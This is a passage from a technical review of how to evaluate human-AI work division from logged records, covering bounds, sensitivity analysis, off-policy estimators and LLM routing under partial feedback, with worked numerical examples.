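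If the allocator also knows the people's weak spots, the raw difference is misleading too. A moderator who hands over the posts in a language she barely reads would have done worse on them than on the ones she kept, so the raw difference understates how much delegation helped.

### What the record proves without assumptions

If the evaluator knows nothing about how the supervisor chose, accuracy could still be anywhere in the earlier ranges, 54% to 94% for the AI alone and 32% to 92% for people alone. The actual accuracy was 86%, so the gain over all-human work is between −6 and +54 points.

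Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, give the general formula, which Robins and Manski derived independently in 1989 and 1990. For scores between 0 and 1, the average difference between the parties over all items, E[*A* − *H*], lies between

*p*E₁[*A*] − (1 − *p*)E₀[*H*] − *p* and *p*E₁[*A*] − (1 − *p*)E₀[*H*] + (1 − *p*).

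For the 1,000 posts, these limits are −38 and +62 points. The range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so no record of this type can show which party is better overall without further assumptions.

Replay narrows some of the ranges to a single number and leaves others unchanged. The table uses the results replay would give in each world, 85% and 50% on the retained posts.

| Measure (percentage points) | Record alone | With replay, world 1 | With replay, world 2 |
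|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the delegated items | −10 to +90 | −10 to +90 | −10 to +90 |
| Effect of keeping the retained items | −20 to +80 | −5 | +30 |
| Gain over all-human work | −6 to +54 | −6 to +54 | −6 to +54 |
| Gain over all-AI work | −8 to +32 | −2 | +12 |
| Gain over random allocation | −7.2 to +40.8 | −3.6 to +20.4 | +4.8 to +28.8 |

In world 2, replay is enough to prove that the allocator beat a lottery. The allocator gained 30 points on the retained posts by keeping them from the AI, and it lost at most ten points on the delegated posts, even if people would have been perfect on them.

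The range for the difference between two proposed rules is also narrower when the rules agree on most items. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show that unknown scores cancel wherever both rules would make the same choice. Suppose the team, without replay, is considering giving the AI either all 400 retained posts or all but 50 of them, and moderators were right on 40 of those 50. The first plan's accuracy would be between 54% and 94%, and the second's between 58% and 93%. The plans differ only on the 50 posts, of which the AI would get between 0 and 50 right, so the first plan's accuracy minus the second's must lie between −4 and +1 points. Subtracting one full range from the other would give the much wider range of −39 to +36 points.

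### The break-even score

The AI got 90% of the delegated posts right, so delegation raised accuracy only if moderators would have scored under 90% on those posts (fewer than 540 correct rulings). Moderators scored 80% on the posts they kept, so delegation lowered accuracy only if they would have done more than ten points better on the posts they gave away.

People who know the work can often judge whether a score like 95% is plausible. If the supervisor was giving the AI obvious spam, it is easy to believe. The break-even score also depends on how much accuracy the team would give up to save the moderators' time. If it would accept a two-point loss on these posts, the break-even score is 92%.

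Sometimes an evaluator knows the direction of the selection but not its strength. Suppose everyone agrees that the supervisor gave the AI the easier posts, so each party would do at least as well on the delegated posts as on the retained ones. People would then have scored at least 80% on the delegated posts, so the effect of delegating them lies between −10 and +10 points. The raw lead of ten points is therefore the largest possible benefit of delegation. Both worlds fit this assumption, so it doesn't rule out either one.

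If the AI received the harder posts, the raw lead is a minimum. Richardson and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT. In each group 500 patients died, or 36% of those who took the drug and 83% of those who didn't. Without assumptions, the drug could have changed the risk of death by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. If the patients who chose AZT were on average at least as ill as the others, the drug reduced the risk of death by at least 48 points. Similarly, if moderators passed the posts they found hardest to the AI, and so would have scored at most 80% on them, delegation raised overall accuracy by at least six points.

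### Limiting how far a hidden factor can sway the choice

Sensitivity analysis is a middle option between assuming exchangeability and assuming nothing. The evaluator supposes that a hidden factor influenced the allocator's choices, sets a limit on how strong that influence could be, and computes which conclusions still hold.

The simplest case has one hidden yes-or-no feature, such as whether a video is clear at a glance. Suppose the feature changes both parties' accuracy by the same amount, *g*, and is more common among delegated items than among retained ones by an amount *d*. Richardson and colleagues show that the raw difference between the parties is then too high by *g* × *d*. For the supervisor's 200 videos, clarity raises accuracy by 30 points, and 80% of delegated videos are clear, compared with 20% of retained ones. The error is 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 points, which accounts for the gap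 between the apparent lead of eight points and the true deficit of ten. In the 1,000-post record, an error of more than ten points would reverse the AI's lead. A feature that raises accuracy by 30 points would cause an error that large if it were just over 33 points more common among the delegated posts. In the AZT example, *g* × *d* would have to reach 48 points, which is much harder to believe.

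Often nobody can name the hidden factor. The marginal sensitivity model avoids the need to, by limiting how much the odds of assignment can change once the hidden information is known. Gao and Yin use this model, as does *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights* (2021). Adapted to delegation, with *e*(*x*, *h*) for the chance that an item goes to the AI given its features and the score a person would get on it, the limit is

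1/Γ ≤ [*e*(*x*, *h*) / (1 − *e*(*x*, *h*))] ÷ [*e*(*x*) / (1 − *e*(*x*))] ≤ Γ.

When Γ is 1, the person's score is unrelated to the choice. As Γ grows, the limit loosens towards no assumption at all. The hidden factor here is the person's own score. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) notes that when the potential scores themselves are the hidden factor, they automatically explain all the remaining selection. Its method also allows for failures of overlap.

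Treating the 1,000 posts as one kind, let *w* be the share of delegated posts that people would have gotten wrong. The odds of delegation are 600*w* to 80 among all posts that people get wrong, and 600 to 400 among all posts. The ratio of these odds is *w*/0.20, so *w* must lie between 20%/Γ and 20% × Γ. The matching limit for posts that people get right makes no difference at the values below.

| Γ | People's accuracy on the delegated posts | Gain over all-human work (points) |
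|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | +6 |
| 1.5 | 70% to 86.7% | +2 to +12 |
| 2 | 60% to 90% | 0 to +18 |
| 4 | 20% to 95% | −3 to +42 |

The conclusion that delegation helped therefore holds for any Γ below 2. World 1 requires a Γ of 4. At the break-even point, the supervisor would have sent the AI about 63% of the posts that moderators would get right and 43% of those they would get wrong, which is only modest selection.

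The recorded features roughly indicate which values of Γ are realistic. Suppose the log in the example of text posts and videos had omitted format. People would have been wrong on 50 of the 600 delegated posts, or 8.3%, compared with 20% of the retained ones, which corresponds to a Γ of 2.4. Omitting one ordinary feature would have been enough to reverse the result, so this record supports delegation only weakly unless the log is unusually complete.

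Gao and Yin apply the model to a different hidden influence, unrecorded information that affects which treatment people choose, such as whether to approve a loan. They learn both a treatment policy for the AI and a rule for which cases to leave to people. For each candidate pair of policy and rule, their method computes the worst result compatible with a given Γ, then picks the pair whose worst result is best.

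Their toy example shows why this caution can favour people. Half of the cases gain 2 units if treated and nothing otherwise, while the other half gain 1 unit if untreated and nothing otherwise. The record doesn't show which half a case belongs to, but people can partly tell, and they choose the better option 80% of the time, for an average of 1.2 units. An AI that treated everyone would average 1.0. Yet the treated cases in the record average 1.6, because people mostly treated those who would benefit, so a naive evaluator would give every case to the AI. With Γ set to 4, the AI's worst possible average is 1.0, so the method leaves the decisions to people.

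In experiments with synthetic data, lending data and data from a stroke trial, the method beat a simple baseline policy by the most when Γ was close to its true value. Overstating Γ reduced the improvement but didn't eliminate it, while understating Γ in the synthetic data could leave no improvement. The method also did well on labels from five real annotators. Gao and Yin built the hidden influence into every test, in the annotator test by deleting some of the best and worst outcomes, and they knew its strength in the first three. A company with an ordinary log has to guess Γ, and the experiments don't show how accurate its guess would be.

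Guerdan and colleagues combined such a limit with their method of cancelling shared unknowns. Using a synthetic copy of about 48,000 patient records, they compared an algorithm choosing patients for a care programme with physicians who chose after seeing its risk score. They measured the share of patients turned away who did not need the programme. Calculating a separate range for each and subtracting showed which did better only for patients aged 65 and over. With the shared unknowns cancelled, the results showed that the algorithm alone did worse for every group except White patients under 65.

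### Agreement among experts as evidence

Sensitivity analysis limits what the unseen scores could be. Another approach tries to infer some of them from cases on which experts always decide alike. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the county learns whether a child was later removed from home only if it investigates. When every worker dismisses a certain kind of report, overlap fails and no statistical adjustment can supply the outcomes. The researchers propose using the workers' agreement in place of the missing outcomes. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then label reports with less than a 5% predicted chance of investigation as not leading to removal.

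On the real hotline data this changed little, because the model could confidently predict very few dismissals. In a partly simulated version with many confidently predicted dismissals, a model trained only on observed outcomes predicted poorly for the dismissed reports, and its errors could be seen only after the researchers added the inferred labels.

However, a confident prediction may reflect a single worker's decisions, since only one person handles each call and the night shift receives different calls from the day shift. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They count a case as consistent only if its prediction does not depend on a few experts. Their final model learns from the experts' decisions on consistent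 cases and from observed outcomes on the rest. On 46,544 hotline referrals, it predicted removals about as well as a model trained on removals alone, and it was considerably better at giving high ranks to cases in which investigators confirmed the allegations or families received services.

The same idea can narrow the range for a delegation record. Suppose moderators removed 99% of the retained posts that contained a certain scam link, whoever was on duty, and 300 of the 600 posts delegated to the AI contained the same link. The moderators would probably have removed nearly all of those 300 too. The evaluator can use the AI's scores to work out the correct ruling on each one and count how often removal was right, say on 285. People's accuracy on all 600 delegated posts must then lie between about 47.5% and 97.5%, which is half the original range but still includes the break-even score of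 90%. This inference is less secure than the one from the hotline data, where workers decided every report, because the supervisor may have kept the blatant scams and delegated the doubtful ones. If moderators never handled doubtful posts, the evaluator can't tell whether they would have agreed on them.

Without correct labels, a method that learns from expert agreement depends on the experts being right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with real emergency-department records and 20 simulated triage experts. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on observed outcomes scored 0.795. When half the experts turned away every woman, their method still scored 0.816, because the experts disagreed about those cases and the method left them out of the set it treated as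 consistent. When all the experts turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, it scored 0.807. But when all the experts turned away every woman, it scored only 0.602, because it treated their shared prejudice as expertise.

The data cannot distinguish the two, but the researchers suggest a warning sign, which is a large change in the gap between men's and women's selection rates once the model learns from the experts. The gap changed by 59 points in the failed case and by 10 to 21 points in the others. A large change can also be a legitimate correction, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether the experts agree for a good reason.

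## Off-policy evaluation: estimating other allocations from logged ones

Sensitivity analysis is for records that may be missing something important. An evaluator has little reason to worry about this when a routing program made every assignment with a known probability and logged everything it used. The evaluator can then estimate how well a different allocation would have done, even one that nobody has tried. This is called off-policy evaluation because it judges one policy with data collected under another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in delegation the action is the choice of party.

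Suppose an insurer receives 600 routine and 400 unusual claims. Its router randomly sends each routine claim to the AI with probability 0.9 and each unusual claim with probability 0.2. The table shows the record if the claims divide in exactly those proportions.

| | Sent to the AI | AI correct | Kept by people | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 routine claims | 540 | 513 (95%) | 60 | 54 (90%) |
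| 400 unusual claims | 80 | 48 (60%) | 320 | 272 (85%) |
| All claims | 620 | 561 (90.5%) | 380 | 326 (85.8%) |

The insurer settled 887 of the 1,000 claims (88.7%) correctly. The AI's raw accuracy is almost five points higher than people's, but only because it received most of the easier, routine claims, as it did with the text posts earlier.

Let π(*x*) be the chance that a proposed rule would send an item with features *x* to the AI. The rule's expected accuracy is

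V(π) = E[π(*X*) × *A* + (1 − π(*X*)) × *H*].

If the AI handles every claim, π is always 1, and if people handle every claim, it is always 0. A rule that gives routine claims to the AI and unusual ones to people sets π to 1 for routine claims and 0 for unusual ones. Half of the *A*s and *H*s in this formula are missing, and the estimators below differ in how they make up for the missing values. All the estimators rely on exchangeability, which the router's random draw guarantees here, and on overlap, which holds because either party can receive either type of claim.

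### Predicting the missing scores

The most obvious approach is to predict what is missing. The evaluator fits one model, *Â*(*x*), to the items the AI handled and another, *Ĥ*(*x*), to the items people handled. Each predicts a party's score from an item's features. The estimate, known as the direct method, is the average over all items of

π(*x*) × *Â*(*x*) + (1 − π(*x*)) × *Ĥ*(*x*).

With only two types of claim, the simplest models are the averages in the table. The AI alone would get 0.95 × 600 + 0.60 × 400 = 810 claims right, or 81%. People alone would get 0.90 × 600 + 0.85 × 400 = 880 right, or 88%. Giving routine claims to the AI and unusual ones to people would get 570 + 340 = 910 right, or 91%. Handing everything to the AI because its raw accuracy is higher would lower the insurer's accuracy by almost eight points.

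The direct method fails when the models are wrong, which can easily happen with these records. Of the 620 claims the AI handled, 540 were routine. Suppose the insurer fits a model that ignores the type of claim and predicts 90% accuracy for every claim. On the claims the AI handled, the model's average error is only half a point, so a quick check would find nothing wrong. But the model also predicts that the AI would be 90% accurate if it handled every claim, which is nine points too high, because unusual claims make up 40% of all claims and only 13% of those the AI handled.

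### Weighting the observed scores

Weighting needs no model of anyone's accuracy. It uses only scores in the record and counts each one as many times as necessary to stand for similar items that went to the other party. The AI received one in five unusual claims, so each one it handled stands for five. Each routine claim it handled stands for 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The estimates are

- all-AI work: 513/0.9 + 48/0.2 = 570 + 240 = 810, or 81%;
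- all-human work: 54/0.1 + 272/0.8 = 540 + 340 = 880, or 88%;
- routine claims to the AI, unusual ones to people: 513/0.9 + 272/0.8 = 570 + 340 = 910, or 91%.

The general formula, called inverse-probability weighting, is the average over all items of *W* × *Y*, where

*W* = *D* × π(*x*)/*e*(*x*) + (1 − *D*) × (1 − π(*x*))/(1 − *e*(*x*)).

The case where the AI handles every item shows why this works. Among items with features *x*, a fraction *e*(*x*) go to the AI. By exchangeability, their average score is what the AI would average on all items with those features. Dividing their scores by *e*(*x*) therefore makes up for the items the AI didn't receive.

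Similar weights give the effect of delegation on the delegated claims. We weight each retained claim by *e*(*x*)/(1 − *e*(*x*)), which is 9 for routine claims and 0.25 for unusual ones, so that the retained claims represent the delegated ones. People would have got 54 × 9 + 272 × 0.25 = 554 of the AI's 620 claims right. The AI got 561 right, so the effect is about +1.1 percentage points.

Weighting needs the right assignment probabilities. A program can log them, but if a supervisor made the choices, the evaluator has to estimate them from the record. If the insurer overlooked the type of claim and used the overall share of 0.62 for every claim, it would get 561/0.62 = 905 for all-AI work, which is the raw accuracy again.

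Weighting fails if one party never receives a certain kind of item. Had every unusual claim gone to people, the AI's total would be 570 out of 1,000, or 57%, which is equivalent to assuming that the AI would get every unusual claim wrong.

### Small probabilities and large weights

Small probabilities make weighted estimates noisy, even when every probability is correct. People handled 60 routine claims, and each counts ten times in the estimate for all-human work, so one more mistake among them would lower the estimate by one point. If routine claims had gone to people with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, people would have handled about six of them, and one more mistake would lower the estimate by ten points.

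The number of claims that reach each party also varies by chance. If the router had happened to keep 70 routine claims instead of 60, and people were still right on 90% of them, the estimate would have been 63/0.1 + 340 = 970, or 97%. With 80 claims, it would have been 106%.

Self-normalised weighting fixes much of this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of items. With 70 routine claims kept, the weights add up to 700 + 400 = 1,100, and 970/1,100 is 88.2%. Another remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces noise but introduces bias. A cap of 5 in the original example would cut the plain estimate for all-human work from 88% to 61%, because the 60 routine claims would count as only 300.

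*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used both remedies on logs from a real pilot to estimate how other rules for choosing the coach's tools and style would have performed. The researchers estimated the original system's probabilities from the log and capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. Users rated only some replies, so the researchers also modelled the chance of a user leaving a rating. They evaluated each turn of a conversation separately and did not claim to measure a rule's long-run value.

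### Combining prediction and weighting

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them. It is the average over all items of

π(*x*) × *Â*(*x*) + (1 − π(*x*)) × *Ĥ*(*x*) + *W* × (*Y* − *Ŷ*),

where *Ŷ* is the predicted score of whichever party handled the item. The last term takes the prediction errors in the record and weights them to represent all items.

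The crude model that predicts 90% accuracy for the AI on every claim shows how the correction works. It first estimates that the AI would get 900 of the 1,000 claims right if it handled them all. On the 540 routine claims the AI handled, the model predicts 486 correct and the AI got 513. Dividing the difference of +27 by 0.9, the probability that a routine claim went to the AI, gives a correction of +30. On the 80 unusual claims the AI handled, the model predicts 72 correct and the AI got 48. Dividing the difference of −24 by 0.2, the probability for unusual claims, gives −120. The corrected total is 900 + 30 − 120 = 810, which matches the AI's true accuracy of 81%.

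The estimate is also correct when the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model is right. Suppose the insurer uses 0.62 for every claim but predicts 95% for routine claims and 60% for unusual ones. The prediction errors then add up to zero within each type, even after the wrong weights are applied, so the estimate stays at 81%. If the insurer uses both the crude model and the wrong probabilities, the estimate is 90.5% and the method provides no improvement.

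For all-AI work, if the evaluator uses probabilities *ê*(*x*) in place of the true *e*(*x*), the bias is the average of

(*Â*(*x*) − *a*(*x*)) × (1 − *e*(*x*)/*ê*(*x*)),

where *a*(*x*) is the AI's true accuracy on items with features *x*. The bias is a product, so it vanishes if either factor is zero, and two small errors leave a much smaller one. A model that is off by five points, with probabilities that are 10% too high, gives a bias of about half a point. None of this protects against a failure of exchangeability, such as a supervisor's unrecorded hunch.

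The next table gives the standard error of each estimate, in percentage points, for 1,000 claims drawn from a long stream with the same proportions. The doubly robust column assumes a correct model.

| Allocation | Accuracy | Plain weighting | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 81% | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| All people | 88% | 7.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Routine to AI, unusual to people | 91% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

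The best rule is the easiest to evaluate, because the existing router makes the same choice on 860 of the 1,000 claims. Estimates for rules that differ more from the router rely on fewer, more heavily weighted claims. The doubly robust estimator does not solve this problem. Even with a correct model, its standard error for assigning every claim to people would be 7.4 points if routine claims reached people with probability 0.01.

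Replay makes this easier because it supplies the AI's score on every item, leaving only people's scores to estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes nobody can run the policy being evaluated, whereas language models can generate new answers cheaply and grading them is the expensive part. That literature also often uses a different kind of weight. *OTROPE* (2026) considers weights that compare how likely two models are to write the same text, and notes that providers often don't reveal those likelihoods. Weighting a delegation record requires only the probability that an item went to each party, which the router's operator can log.

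### Learning to divide work from records of human decisions

The same estimators can help design a router as well as evaluate one. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) used records of decisions made entirely by people to train both an AI to make some of the future decisions and a router to choose between that AI and a person. "Bandit feedback" means that the records include only the result of the chosen action.

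The AI had handled none of the recorded cases, so its results had to come from cases in which people happened to do what it would have done. Suppose staff sent a coupon to 80 of 100 similar customers, and the AI would send none. If 14 of the 20 customers without a coupon bought something, each of the 14 counts five times, and the estimate for the AI is 70 purchases per 100 customers. For each case in the record, the training objective adds

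*d* × (*r* − *c*) + (1 − *d*) × *w* × *r*,

where *d* is the chance that the router picks a person, *r* is the recorded reward, *c* is the cost of the person's time, and *w* is the AI's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the estimated probability that people would take it. The person's reward needs no weight, because people handled every case. The weights therefore correct for which action people chose, whereas in the insurer's record they correct for which party handled the claim.

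Gao and colleagues compared people alone, the AI alone, a two-stage method that trains the AI first and then the router, and a joint method that trains both together. Joint training lets the AI give up accuracy on cases the router will send to people. They tested the methods on labelled images and texts. Each action was a choice of label, and a correct label earned a reward of 1. Because the true labels were known, they could score every possible choice. They estimated people's action probabilities from the record and capped the weights at 10.

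On Scene, a set of images with simulated experts, the joint method earned 423 points when a human answer cost 0.3, against 341 for people alone and 376 for the AI alone. On a set of images labelled by real crowd workers, the joint method earned 79, people alone 54 and the AI alone 67. The table gives results for Focus, a set of text passages that five crowd workers had each labelled. Its last column shows a version that also chooses which worker to ask.

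| Cost of a human answer | People | AI | Joint method | Joint method, choosing the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 | 257.3 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

When human answers were free, the joint method only matched people, and at a cost of 0.05 its lead was within the margin of error. Its clearest gain came at a cost of 0.1. Choosing which worker to ask helped more, and the router learned never to ask the fifth worker, who was right only 64% of the time. On this dataset, though, finding the best worker was worth more than dividing the passages. The second worker was right 93% of the time, and the costs in the table imply 300 test passages, so always asking that worker would have earned about 279 points at no cost and 249 at a cost of 0.1, more than any method in the table.

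The gain from teamwork also shrank as the AI improved. On the crowd-labelled images, using a slightly larger network raised the AI's own total from 66.5 to 77.7 and cut the joint method's advantage over the AI alone from 12.7 points to 8.7. All the AIs in these tests were very small neural networks, so the results are weak evidence of how much people would add to a current model.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, extended the method to kinds of cases in which people never take certain actions. They show that weighting then understates the AI's average reward by exactly the reward it would have earned from those actions, just as the insurer's estimate fell to 57%. Their remedy is to assume that if people always choose the same action in a certain kind of case, the alternative is worse, which is similar to the use of expert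 agreement on the child-maltreatment hotline. They prove that the resulting bias is no larger than the loss from people's own mistakes in those cases. They also add a check that gives people any case unlike those in the record.

Both papers assume exchangeability, and the 2021 paper explicitly excludes experts who have information the algorithm lacks. This is a serious restriction for delegation, because such information is one of the main reasons to keep people involved. The version with several workers is closest to an ordinary delegation record because it also weights by the probability that a particular person received the case, but the simulated experiments assigned cases to people at random. Gao and colleagues describe records that mix human and AI decisions as a harder problem and leave it for future work.

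### Routers that see only the chosen model's result

Companies that route questions among several language models also observe only the chosen model's outcome. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a router that makes a larger model look worse than it is by sending it the harder questions. They consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context contain enough information to correct for this.

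In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router on logs that record only the chosen model's result. They use the doubly robust formula to estimate what each model would have scored on each question, minus its cost, and then train the router to minimize the shortfall from the best estimated choice. They assume exchangeability and overlap. On two public benchmarks their method outperformed earlier ones, and ignoring the old router's bias made routing considerably worse.

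Most work on this problem simulates logs with missing feedback. Researchers take a benchmark in which every model has answered every question, hide all but one score per question, and then check the router against the full set of answers. But the researchers decide what to hide, so the simulated logs usually lack the unrecorded reasons for choosing a model that make real logs hard to interpret.

*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of missing feedback by training 13 routers to choose among seven models, once with every model's result on every question and once with the result of a single model picked at random. Because the choice was random, the partial log was incomplete but not biased. The router's goal is to pick the fastest model that answers correctly. With partial feedback, accuracy rose by 24.7 points on average, but a combined measure of correctness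 and speed fell by more than 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues explain that a router shown only a slow model's correct answer has no information about whether a fast model would also have been right, so it learns to favor the safer choice. One router ended up sending every question to the largest model, which was right 89% of the time but was the fastest correct model for only 9% of questions. A delegation system could similarly keep paying for human work that the AI would have done equally well.

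In *RouterWorld*, most routers barely improved when their own choices generated more training data over five rounds, because a router that rarely picks a model learns little about it. The exception was BaRP, which deliberately varies its choices during training. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which a router still learning to correct an expert's answers may rate the expert as too costly and stop asking.

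*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its router, BaRP, outperformed routers trained with every model's score. BaRP averaged 73.6% on five familiar tasks, compared with 65.4% for the better of two such routers and 70.9% for always using the largest model. This doesn't show that routers learn better from less feedback, since the methods also differ in design. In the simulation, BaRP could also see several models' scores on one question, whereas a real log would contain only one, because training went through the same questions 100 times and drew a new choice of model each time.

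The results were less favourable in Bao, Tian and colleagues' *OrcaRouter* (2026). Four routers that learned only from the chosen model's result scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on a combined scale of accuracy and cost, while always using the single best model scored 70.3. Routers fitted with every model's result scored 73.5 to 74.1, but Bao and colleagues fitted those on the test questions, so the difference overstates the value of full feedback. The version they deployed scored 72.1. They first trained it on questions that every model had answered, then let it learn from single results.

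### When users choose the model for reasons the log omits

None of these routers can correct for reasons that aren't in the log. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study the harder case where users choose a model themselves and their reasons also affect how they rate it. In one of their examples, a reader who likes concise prose picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly.

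This can reverse a ranking. Suppose 20% of readers like short summaries and rate a terse model 0.95 and a wordy one 0.60. The other 80% rate the terse model 0.50 and the wordy one 0.80. If everyone uses the model they prefer, the terse model averages 0.95 in the log and the wordy one 0.80. Across all readers, the terse model would average 0.59 and the wordy one 0.76. Weighting couldn't correct the order unless the log recorded readers' tastes.

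Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large log of users' own choices, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and replay of each model on stored requests. They use replay to learn what a model would have written and the experiment to learn how users would have rated it.

Let *r*(*x*, *m*) be the average rating in the experiment for output *m* on request *x*. The value of model *k* on that request is

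*q*(*x*, *k*) = average of *r*(*x*, *m*) over the outputs *m* that model *k* generates for *x*,

and averaging *q*(*x*, *k*) over all requests gives the model's overall value. They prove that the experiment and replay together determine both quantities under five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random, so the readers who see an output are not there because they like that model.
- Replay generates outputs as the model would have in use, and the experiment covers the same range of outputs.
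- Users with the same hidden tastes would rate the same output to the same request alike in the log, in the experiment and in future use.
- Given the request and the model, the user's hidden tastes don't affect the output. The model affects the rating only through what it writes, so its brand name must not matter.
- The requests in the experiment represent the ones the evaluator cares about.

The proof follows directly from these conditions. Because of random assignment and the assumption about hidden tastes, each output in the experiment is rated by a typical mix of users for that request. The average rating is therefore free of self-selection and applies to the same output in replay. The proof does not use the large log. More logged data can make the estimates more precise, but it cannot replace the experiment.

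The experiment alone would give an unbiased overall average for each model it includes. With replay, we can also estimate how models compare on a particular request, and use ratings of one model's outputs to improve estimates for similar outputs from another.

Jin and Syrgkanis then tested six ways of using the log, from ignoring it to relying on it entirely. One benchmark had 48 news articles, each summarized once by each of 20 models, and a language model rated every summary on four criteria. They simulated the log and the experiment by resampling these ratings for four types of user. They measured regret, the average rating lost by recommending something other than the best model for each article.

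| Method | Log 2,000, experiment 20 | Log 2,000, experiment 200 | Log 20,000, experiment 20 | Log 20,000, experiment 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

Using the log helped with 20 experimental ratings, but with 200, the experimental ratings alone did slightly better. Both differences are small. The log's length should not affect the method that ignores it, yet that method's regret with 20 ratings fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew. This change is presumably due to chance, and it is about as large as the differences between methods. Using only the log also worked well, which suggests that the simulated bias did little harm to recommendations in this benchmark. The theorem shows that such bias can be serious, but these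 results don't show how serious it usually is.

The doubly robust correction often increased the error of the estimates. For each model's overall value, it reduced the typical error of the log-only method from 0.048 to 0.039, but nearly doubled that of the experiment-only method, from 0.084 to 0.161. An experiment that spreads 100 ratings over 20 models has about five for each, and the correction multiplies every prediction error by 20. If the predictions have little bias, the correction mostly adds noise.

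Jin and Syrgkanis's other benchmark used stored solutions to programming problems. One method used the log to learn which features of a solution mattered and the experiment to learn how much. It did well when the score mostly rewarded small, focused changes, and fell behind when the score mostly rewarded fixing the bug, which those features predicted poorly. They conclude that no method is best everywhere and that a live randomised trial should confirm any decision to deploy.

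Their result applies only partly to delegation. Replay works only for AI, so the result can be used to compare two AI systems that might handle the delegated items, but not to fill in the moderators' missing answers. What a moderator knows but never records also affects the ruling itself, which violates the fourth assumption. To evaluate the human side, the evaluator needs people to handle some randomly chosen items.

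### Switching models partway through a task

All these methods treat an item as a single decision, and replay becomes unreliable when an AI agent works in many steps. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) interrupted agents that were fixing software bugs and let another model finish the job. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point. After an early switch, between 74% and 77% of runs diverged at the next action, and only 3% to 8% of the later steps in the old log still matched what happened. Using the new model's own earlier run on the same bug to predict the outcome gave the wrong answer in all five cases where either that run or the real one succeeded. Five cases are very few, and the small models in the study solved at most 3% of the bugs, but the changes in the agents' actions were large and consistent. Weighting is impractical here because it multiplies the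 probabilities of every step. If a router chose between two models by coin toss at each of 50 steps, it would follow any particular sequence of choices about once in a quadrillion runs.

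## Fixed routing rules and comparison at the cutoff

The insurer could evaluate other allocations because its router sometimes sent routine claims to people and unusual ones to the AI. Many routers use no randomness. Suppose a program gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100, the AI handles every claim that scores 60 or more, and people handle the rest. The probability that the AI gets a claim is then 1 for scores of 60 or more and 0 for lower scores, so overlap fails for every claim.

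Reweighting cannot fix this, because the AI handled no low-scoring claims to reweight. A prediction model can still estimate the AI's outcomes on those claims, but only by extrapolating from high-scoring ones. The doubly robust correction cannot adjust these estimates, because it needs the model's prediction errors on low-scoring claims, and none were observed.

*DOLCE* (2025) describes two responses to a failure of overlap, which are accepting a range of possible values or evaluating a different rule that stays within what the data cover. The second is almost useless under a fixed threshold, because the data fully cover only the rule already in use.

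### Withheld answers as missing data

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, study models that may decline to answer. In their main example, a company offers a free image-recognition service that declines some images and a paid version that answers every time. A customer who has tried only the free version wants to know how good the paid one is. In another example, radiologists read the scans that a model declines, but the hospital expects to have to rely on the model for those scans sometimes.

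They treat the withheld answers as missing data and define the counterfactual score, the average score the model would have if it could never decline. In delegation this is E[*A*], the accuracy of all-AI work. An evaluator can recover it under two conditions. One is exchangeability for the AI's score, which holds automatically if the test items played no part in training, because the model decides whether to answer without seeing the correct label. The other is that for some fixed ε > 0,

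P(the model answers | *X* = *x*) ≥ ε for every *x*.

The overlap condition requires, in part, that the AI have some chance of handling every input. A model that declines some inputs can meet this requirement only if it declines them partly at random, which a model with a fixed threshold does not do.

When both conditions hold, Choe and colleagues use the doubly robust estimator. They tested it on simulated data with two classifiers that answered 20% of the time near their decision boundaries and 80% of the time elsewhere. The classifiers were 86% and 81% accurate on the inputs they answered. If they had answered every input, they would have been 86% and 74% accurate, so the accuracies on answered inputs showed less than half of the gap between them. The table shows how often a 95% interval for the gap missed the true value in 1,000 runs of 2,000 inputs each. A sound method should miss about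 5% of the time.

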